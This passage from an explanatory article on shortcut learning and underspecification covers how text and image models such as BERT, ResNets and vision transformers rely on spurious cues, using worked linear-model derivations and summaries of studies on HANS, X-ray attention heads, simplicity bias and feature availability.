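| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original pictures, and the best scored 37.9%. GPT-4o's low score was inevitable because the researchers selected questions it had got wrong, but the other models' low scores show that the same features mislead models from different companies.

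The generated pictures are a fairer test, but the check on them was loose. A model that got half the pictures right with or without the feature would still show a 30-point drop by chance about 13% of the time, and each question had three chances to pass, so some of the 124 patterns may be accidental.

Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its accuracy on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%, so it could often identify the right answer once warned. Fine-tuning helped more. When Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on generated pictures for some of the patterns, its accuracy on the other patterns rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. But its overall performance fell by 14%, much as training on random backgrounds had made a classifier worse on ordinary pictures.

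All of these models are older than the leading systems of late 2026, which may do much better. The experiment also tested only one finished version of each model, so it can't show whether another training run would have learned different shortcuts.

### Attention heads that respond to marks on X-rays

Hospitals often print text in the corner of an X-ray, and a classifier could use this text as a cue, like the metal token. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for the part of a network that responds to such text. A vision transformer divides a picture into small squares and processes them much as BERT processes words. The model they studied has 144 attention heads.

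One head concentrated unusually strongly on single squares. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, it gave the top-left corner more than twice as much attention per square as the centre. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi used an editing program to replace the corner text with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by an average factor of 1.52 in those 123 images and hardly changed in the other 77. Fine-tuning the whole network on X-rays hardly helped, since the head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi also found similar heads in two other vision transformers.

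They then switched off the head in a classifier fine-tuned to diagnose chest conditions. If the head carried a shortcut, diagnoses should have changed mostly for the affected images. Instead, diagnoses changed for 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. Switching off three suspicious heads together changed the diagnoses for 9.8% of the affected images and 11.7% of the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the shortcut in many places, so removing a few heads doesn't disable it.

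A simpler explanation is that the head attends to the text but the diagnosis doesn't depend on it. The head was first found in a network trained only on ImageNet, which could not have learned any connection between hospital text and disease. It may simply respond to sharp contrast, which printed letters have. The editing experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because it measured the head's attention but not whether the diagnosis changed. The evidence for a shortcut was much stronger in the GPT-2 film-review model, where switching off a few heads removed most of the harm caused by misleading actors' names.

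## Why text and image models fail in the same way

Training works in much the same way for BERT, which processes sentences, and a ResNet, which processes photographs. A program repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on examples in which a cue and the intended feature usually agree. The earlier two-weight example reproduces the main kinds of failure if its cue varies in strength.

### A linear model with two features

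Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1. The intended feature $x_1$ always equals $y$, and the cue $x_2$ equals $ay$ throughout training, where the positive number $a$ is the cue's strength. In pictures of cows, $x_1$ could stand for the animal's shape and $x_2$ for the grass, with a larger $a$ if the grass fills more of the picture. The model computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and answers with its sign. Because $y^2 = 1$, the squared error is the same for every training example:

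$$(y - w_1x_1 - w_2x_2)^2 = (1 - w_1 - aw_2)^2$$

All weights with $w_1 + aw_2 = 1$ therefore fit perfectly, including (1, 0), which ignores the cue.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so each step changes $w_2$ by $a$ times as much as $w_1$. If both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio $1:a$ until the error disappears, which happens at

$$(w_1, w_2) = \frac{(1, a)}{1 + a^2}.$$

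This is the perfect solution closest to the starting point. We can test it by reversing the cue in a positive example, so that $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -a$. The score is then $(1-a^2)/(1+a^2)$.

| Cue strength $a$ | Weights after training | Score with the cue reversed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.6 | right |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | undecided |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.6 | wrong |

With the strong cue, the error disappears before the weight on the intended feature exceeds 0.2. Researchers call this *gradient starvation* because the error that the cue has already removed no longer produces a gradient for learning other features.

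Real networks start from random weights. If the two weights start at $(u, v)$, the score with the cue reversed is

$$s = \frac{1-a^2}{1+a^2} + \frac{2a}{1+a^2}\,(au - v).$$

The first term is the same in every run, and the second depends on the seed. When $a = 1$, as in the earlier example, the first term vanishes and $s = u - v$, so the result depends only on the seed. When $a = 2$, the result also depends on how large the random weights are. If they are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, only about one run in 2,500 gets the reversed example right. With a standard deviation of 1, 37% of runs do, although the training data are equally ambiguous in both cases.

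### When the training data reward the cue

In the example so far, a model can ignore the cue and still score perfectly. Now suppose that the intended feature has the wrong sign in 10% of the training examples, while the cue always equals the label. The only weights with zero error are (0, 1), because any weight on $x_1$ causes errors on some examples. Every run ends at these weights regardless of its seed and is wrong when the cue reverses, so this is a structural failure.

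*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* cites the standard example, a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues of a network that diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. The network relied strongly on surgical ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, so a network that ignored the ink could not get the best possible score. But if a network is meant to help make the diagnosis, doctors won't have drawn the ink yet.

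Neither trying more seeds nor collecting more data of the same kind can fix a structural failure. When the data are merely ambiguous, they lack some combinations of features, such as a cow without grass. Adding these combinations can settle which features the model relies on without lowering the benchmark score.

This kind of ambiguity also arises without text, images or a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues fitted a standard epidemic model to simulated early case counts. The model has a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$, but early in an epidemic cases grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so the counts determine only that difference. Different pairs of values fitted the counts equally well but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The pair that the fitting procedure returned depended on its initial guess for $D$.

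### Simple features crowd out complex ones

A model can also rely on a cue because its training favours that cue. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify by that feature alone. Their simplest feature was positive for one class and negative for the other, so one piece was enough. In their more complex features, the classes alternated in five bands, which takes four pieces.

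In one experiment, researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and 49 banded ones. Each feature alone was enough to determine the label. To test whether a network depended on a feature, the researchers shuffled that feature's values between examples. Shuffling all 49 banded features together did not change the predictions, while shuffling the simple one reduced accuracy to chance. This happened in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. The networks were able to learn the banded features, and reached 100% accuracy with them when the researchers removed the simple one.

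Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. If the input has $d$ dimensions, the weight on the simple feature ends up roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the weight on the banded feature, which hardly changes from its starting value.

In one image experiment, each input was a handwritten digit stacked on top of a small photograph. One class always combined a zero with a car, and the other a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers, including ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone scored 95.4%. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports, however, that such networks do respond to the photograph when only the highest-ranked components of what they have learned are kept. A network may therefore learn a feature that does not affect its answer,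 much as BERT's internal representations contain information about syntax that its answers on HANS do not reflect.

Networks can even learn a simple feature instead of a more accurate one. In another experiment, the simple feature gave the right answer 95% of the time and the banded features 100% of the time. Networks of six sizes used only the simple feature and scored 94–95% on new examples. This is neither a structural failure nor underspecification, since a rule that scored five points higher was available. The networks got at least 98% of the training examples right, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning the better rule. Training several networks and averaging their predictions didn't help, because they all ignored the same features.

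Image networks can learn to rely on a cue as small as one pixel. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in each CIFAR-10 training picture, using the same position and colour for every picture in a class. They then tested the trained networks on unmodified pictures, where chance accuracy is 10%. Accuracy fell from 94.0% to 15.6% for a ResNet-18 and from 87.5% to 18.2% for a small vision transformer, so the weakness was not specific to convolutional networks.

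By the time the ResNet reached 90% accuracy on its training pictures, its weights had moved much less than in ordinary training. This fits the linear example, where training stops at the nearest solution. But when Wu and colleagues started from a ResNet already trained on clean pictures, it still learned the shortcut. A linear model that starts at (1, 0) would have no error, so it would stay there. The ResNet may behave differently because the usual loss for classifiers never quite reaches zero, so training can keep adding weight to a cue even after the answers are right.

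Networks also seem to use simple cues in more realistic pictures. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained to classify textures often rely on a few coarse patterns, even though the many fine patterns predict the label better. The paper attributes this reliance to gradient starvation.

### Availability against predictiveness

A feature may be easy for a network to use because it is simple or because it is large. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *availability* for everything that makes a network rely on a feature more than its *predictivity* justifies. Predictivity is how often the feature points to the correct label.

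Researchers generated data with two noisy features, an intended feature and a shortcut cue, and hid both in a 100-dimensional input. They multiplied the cue by a constant to make it more available to the network. Because some use of a predictive cue is legitimate, they measured bias by comparing each network with the statistically ideal classifier. In one setting, the intended feature was right 90% of the time and the cue 85%, but the cue was 64 times as large. By the standard formula for such data, the ideal classifier gives the intended feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the cue. The networks relied on the cue far more than that, and deeper networks did so more than shallow ones.

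Linear networks showed little bias, unlike the two-weight example, where a larger cue gets more influence. The results differ because of noise. When both features are sometimes wrong independently, only one set of weights is best, and a linear model can offset the cue's larger scale by giving it a smaller weight. In the two-weight example, the features always agree during training, so training doesn't correct the larger cue's early advantage.

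Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks are unbiased in a simplified setting with almost no noise, but by a different measure. They rescale a feature and check whether the shape of the learned function changes, and in a linear network it doesn't. The function in their proof is the same solution as $(1,a)/(1+a^2)$, so it would still get a reversed cue wrong whenever $a > 1$. For networks with ReLU units, the most common kind of nonlinearity, their theory predicts a bias towards the feature with the larger product

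$$a_i\,\mu_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's availability and $\mu_i$ increases with its predictivity. For features that are right 90% and 85% of the time, $\mu$ is 1.28 and 1.04. The less reliable feature therefore wins once it is about 1.24 times as available. The proof covers very wide two-layer networks and relies on approximations, so the exact threshold shouldn't be applied to a ResNet.

ResNets can favour a larger feature over a more reliable one. Hermann and colleagues drew pictures with a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape indicated the class. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, and when one shape was four times as large as the other, it relied more on that shape even if its colour was a less reliable guide to the class. In photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the networks relied on the background more than an ideal classifier would.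 They relied on it less when the researchers enlarged the bird, covered parts of the background or removed its colour. A background may therefore become a shortcut partly because it takes up so much of the picture.

### Which features pretrained language models adopt

The size of a feature is harder to define for text. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) instead measures how easily a classifier can learn to detect a feature from a model's representations. The measure, *minimum description length*, is the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values using a classifier that learns as they are sent. A feature that the classifier learns quickly needs few bits.

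Researchers built 20 small datasets to test whether a model could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. One dataset covered the word "ever", which usually needs a negation in the right place. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" isn't. A model can use the presence of a negative word as a cue, even though the rule depends on the word's position in the sentence structure. The researchers varied the share of training examples that contained the cue but were ungrammatical, from zero to 50%, and recorded how many of these counterexamples a model needed before it followed the intended rule almost perfectly.

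Models needed fewer counterexamples the easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the cue. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the cue, models learned the right rule without any counterexamples. Ambiguous training data are therefore harmless if pretraining has made the intended feature easier to extract than the cue.

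This helps explain why BERT fails on HANS even though, as Lovering and colleagues note, a probe can identify who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy. For BERT to use that information, it has to be about as easy to extract as the overlap between words. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to reinforcement learning, which is also used to train later chatbots.

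Lovering and colleagues point out that their evidence is only correlational, but Yang and Park provide causal evidence from their artificial geometry task. When they fed a model the true coordinates of each city, its accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities rose from 17% to 90%. Shuffled coordinates left accuracy at 17%, so the improvement came from having the right information in a usable form.

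Description length can also show how much evidence a learner needs. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule $p$ costs $L(p)$ bits to write down, plus an average of $D(p)$ extra bits per example for what it predicts badly. With $N$ examples, the intended rule becomes cheaper than the shortcut once

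$$N > \frac{L(p_{\text{intended}}) - L(p_{\text{shortcut}})}{D(p_{\text{shortcut}}) - D(p_{\text{intended}})}.$$

Applying this to MNLI suggests how weak the incentive to learn syntax is. In 89% of the pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, the premise entails the hypothesis. A model that uses only this percentage needs about 0.49 bits per pair to specify the label, or about 1,200 bits for all 2,419 pairs. A rule that labels all of them correctly shortens the total description only if the rule itself takes fewer than 1,200 extra bits to describe. That is about 150 characters of plain text, far too few to describe English syntax from scratch. It might be enough for a model that learned most of the syntax in pretraining, which fits the finding that BERT stays near chance on HANS without pretraining.

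Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of digits with added colour cues and watermarks. The networks moved from one feature to another in the order the theory predicts, even though real training doesn't literally search for the shortest description. The theory also implies that more data can do harm, because a complicated cue, such as a large set of marks identifying each picture's source, is not worth learning from a few examples but may be worth learning from many.

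### Sorting the earlier cases by cause

When all runs share a failure, repeated training alone can't show whether the failure is structural. Another test is to change the training data to remove the shortcut, then check whether the model's score on the ordinary test set falls. If the score doesn't fall, the failure was not structural, because an equally accurate model exists without it.

| Case | Evidence | Most likely cause |
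|---|---|---|
| BERT on swapped subjects and objects | 0% to 66% correct across 100 runs | underspecification |
| BERT on passives | at most 4% correct in every run | shared preference and weak evidence |
| BERT on argument comprehension | about 50% in every successful run once the cues were balanced | shared preference for cues in the warrants |
| BERT and gender stereotypes | strength varies widely and is almost unrelated to accuracy | underspecification of the amount |
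| ResNets on pixelated pictures | average drop of 56 points, about 11 points between best and worst run | mostly shared, partly underspecification |
| Image classifiers and backgrounds | training on random backgrounds lowers ordinary accuracy | partly structural |
| Chest drains and surgical ink | the cue carries a doctor's judgement | largely structural |

Adding HANS-like training pairs removed the failures that all 100 BERT runs share on HANS without lowering MNLI accuracy, so these failures are not structural. They must come from a preference common to all the runs, from too little evidence in MNLI, or from both.

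The scattered failures probably involve a weaker form of the same preference. Most runs still leaned towards word overlap on the swaps, and the seed determined how strongly. In the formula for $s$, this corresponds to a negative first term and a non-negligible second term. Gender stereotyping looks similar, because its strength varied between runs but no run was free of it.

An image classifier can rely too heavily on a cue even when the cue is useful. Backgrounds help to identify objects, but the networks that Hermann and colleagues tested relied on them more than their usefulness justified.

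### Are the rules really equivalent on MNLI?

One objection is that MNLI is not ambiguous. It contains a few hundred pairs in which the premise includes every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it, so a model that uses syntax should score higher than one that relies on word overlap. If so, the two rules are not equally good, and BERT hasn't learned its training data well enough.

The difference is real, but too small to detect with this benchmark. The exceptions account for only 0.07 percentage points of the score, or six or seven pairs in a test set of 9,815. Two BERT runs typically disagree on about 7% of the test pairs, which alone gives the difference between their scores a standard error of up to 0.27 points. Reliably detecting a 0.07-point advantage could take around half a million test pairs.

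The near-optimal set therefore needs a width. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest loss of accuracy that still counts as "about the same":

$$F^*_\epsilon = \{\, f \in F : R_P(f) \le R_{\min} + \epsilon \,\}$$

Here $R_{\min}$ is the lowest error rate that the pipeline can reach. The exceptions exclude the overlap rule from the set if $\epsilon$ is zero, but not if it is a tenth of a point. The sensible choice for $\epsilon$ is the smallest difference that the developer's own test can detect, because the developer cannot choose between models that are closer than that.

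A large $\epsilon$ would make the argument too easy, since almost any training procedure is underspecified if a ten-point difference counts as a tie. D'Amour and colleagues check for this by reasoning that if the set is too wide, models with higher ordinary scores should also do better on the stress test. Their BERT models pass this check on HANS, where the rank correlation between HANS and MNLI accuracy was close to zero. They ran the same check on 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. These models performed almost equally well on the British population they came from but differed much more on other people, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.135. The objection that $\epsilon$ is too large is stronger for the difference between the two clusters of BERT models that Juneja and colleagues found than for the variation within the larger cluster.

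The linear example shows why a few exceptions have so little influence during training. Set $a = 1$ and let the cue have the wrong sign in a fraction $q$ of the examples. Only the weights (1, 0) now fit every example perfectly, so the data are no longer ambiguous. Gradient descent reduces the error in the sum $w_1 + w_2$ at a rate proportional to $1 - q$, but the error in the difference $w_1 - w_2$ at a rate proportional to $q$. If one example in a thousand is an exception, the difference converges 999 times more slowly. By the time the sum has covered 99% of the distance to its final value, the difference has covered about 0.5%. The difference is the model's score when the cue is reversed, so its behaviour on a stress test still depends almost entirely on its starting weights.

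With unlimited training, this model would reach (1, 0) from any starting point. BERT's accuracy on HANS likewise keeps rising after its accuracy on MNLI has levelled off, so the objection is correct that MNLI contains some evidence for syntax. But underspecification is a property of the whole training procedure, which usually stops after three passes over the data, and that procedure produces models that have equal scores but follow different rules.

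### Where text and images differ

Text and image cues often have different sources. Many of the cues in MNLI come from crowdworkers' habits, such as writing a contradiction by adding "not", and have little to do with entailment. Many cues in photographs reflect patterns in the world. Grazing cows, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, are usually surrounded by grass. Image cues are therefore more likely to be useful outside the dataset and to cause partly structural failures. There are exceptions, since BERT's gender stereotypes also reflect the world, and a hospital's metal token on an X-ray is an accidental cue, like the crowdworkers' habits.

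BERT was also pretrained, whereas the 50 ResNets started from random weights. In the linear example, pretraining sets the starting point $(u, v)$. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) argues that predicting hidden words makes a model more robust to cues that consist of particular words. This may not help with word overlap, which is a relation between two sentences. Models also need a lot of text to develop a preference for linguistic structure over surface features. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) pretrained versions of RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words and found that the models learned to represent linguistic features before they came to prefer them.

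Pretraining can also introduce cues. *LEVI* (2024) uses a result by Xue and colleagues (2023), which the linear example illustrates. If the cue never appears in the fine-tuning data, then $x_2 = 0$ in every example, the gradient for $w_2$ is zero, and $w_2$ keeps its pretrained value. Clean fine-tuning data therefore don't necessarily remove a shortcut. The models in Yang and Park's study that generalised best tended to change their weights least during fine-tuning, but in the one-pixel experiment, a small change accompanied a shortcut. Staying close to the starting weights helps only if they already favour the right feature. Yang and Park tested only transformers trained on text-like sequences, so whether their explanation holds for image networks is unknown.

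Fine-tuned image classifiers usually share one loss basin, while fine-tuned BERT models can fall into two. Separate basins may make the differences between BERT models larger or harder to undo, but underspecification doesn't require them. In the linear example, all the perfect solutions lie on a straight line with no barrier between them, and the seed can still determine which one training reaches. The fine-tuned BiT models also differed on low-contrast pictures despite sharing their pretraining.

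Counterexamples are much easier to write than to photograph. Swapping two nouns in one sentence of an entailed pair removes the entailment, and a template can produce a thousand such pairs. To test whether a model recognizes a cow without grass, researchers have to find a photo of a cow on a beach or paste a cow into one, which can leave visible edges. Separating texture from shape is even harder, and critics argue that the best-known attempt left some shape information in the textures. Image generators have made image counterexamples easier to produce, but someone still has to check them.

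The BERT runs appear to differ from one another more than the ResNets do, perhaps partly because HANS isolates one cue while pixelation damages many features at once.
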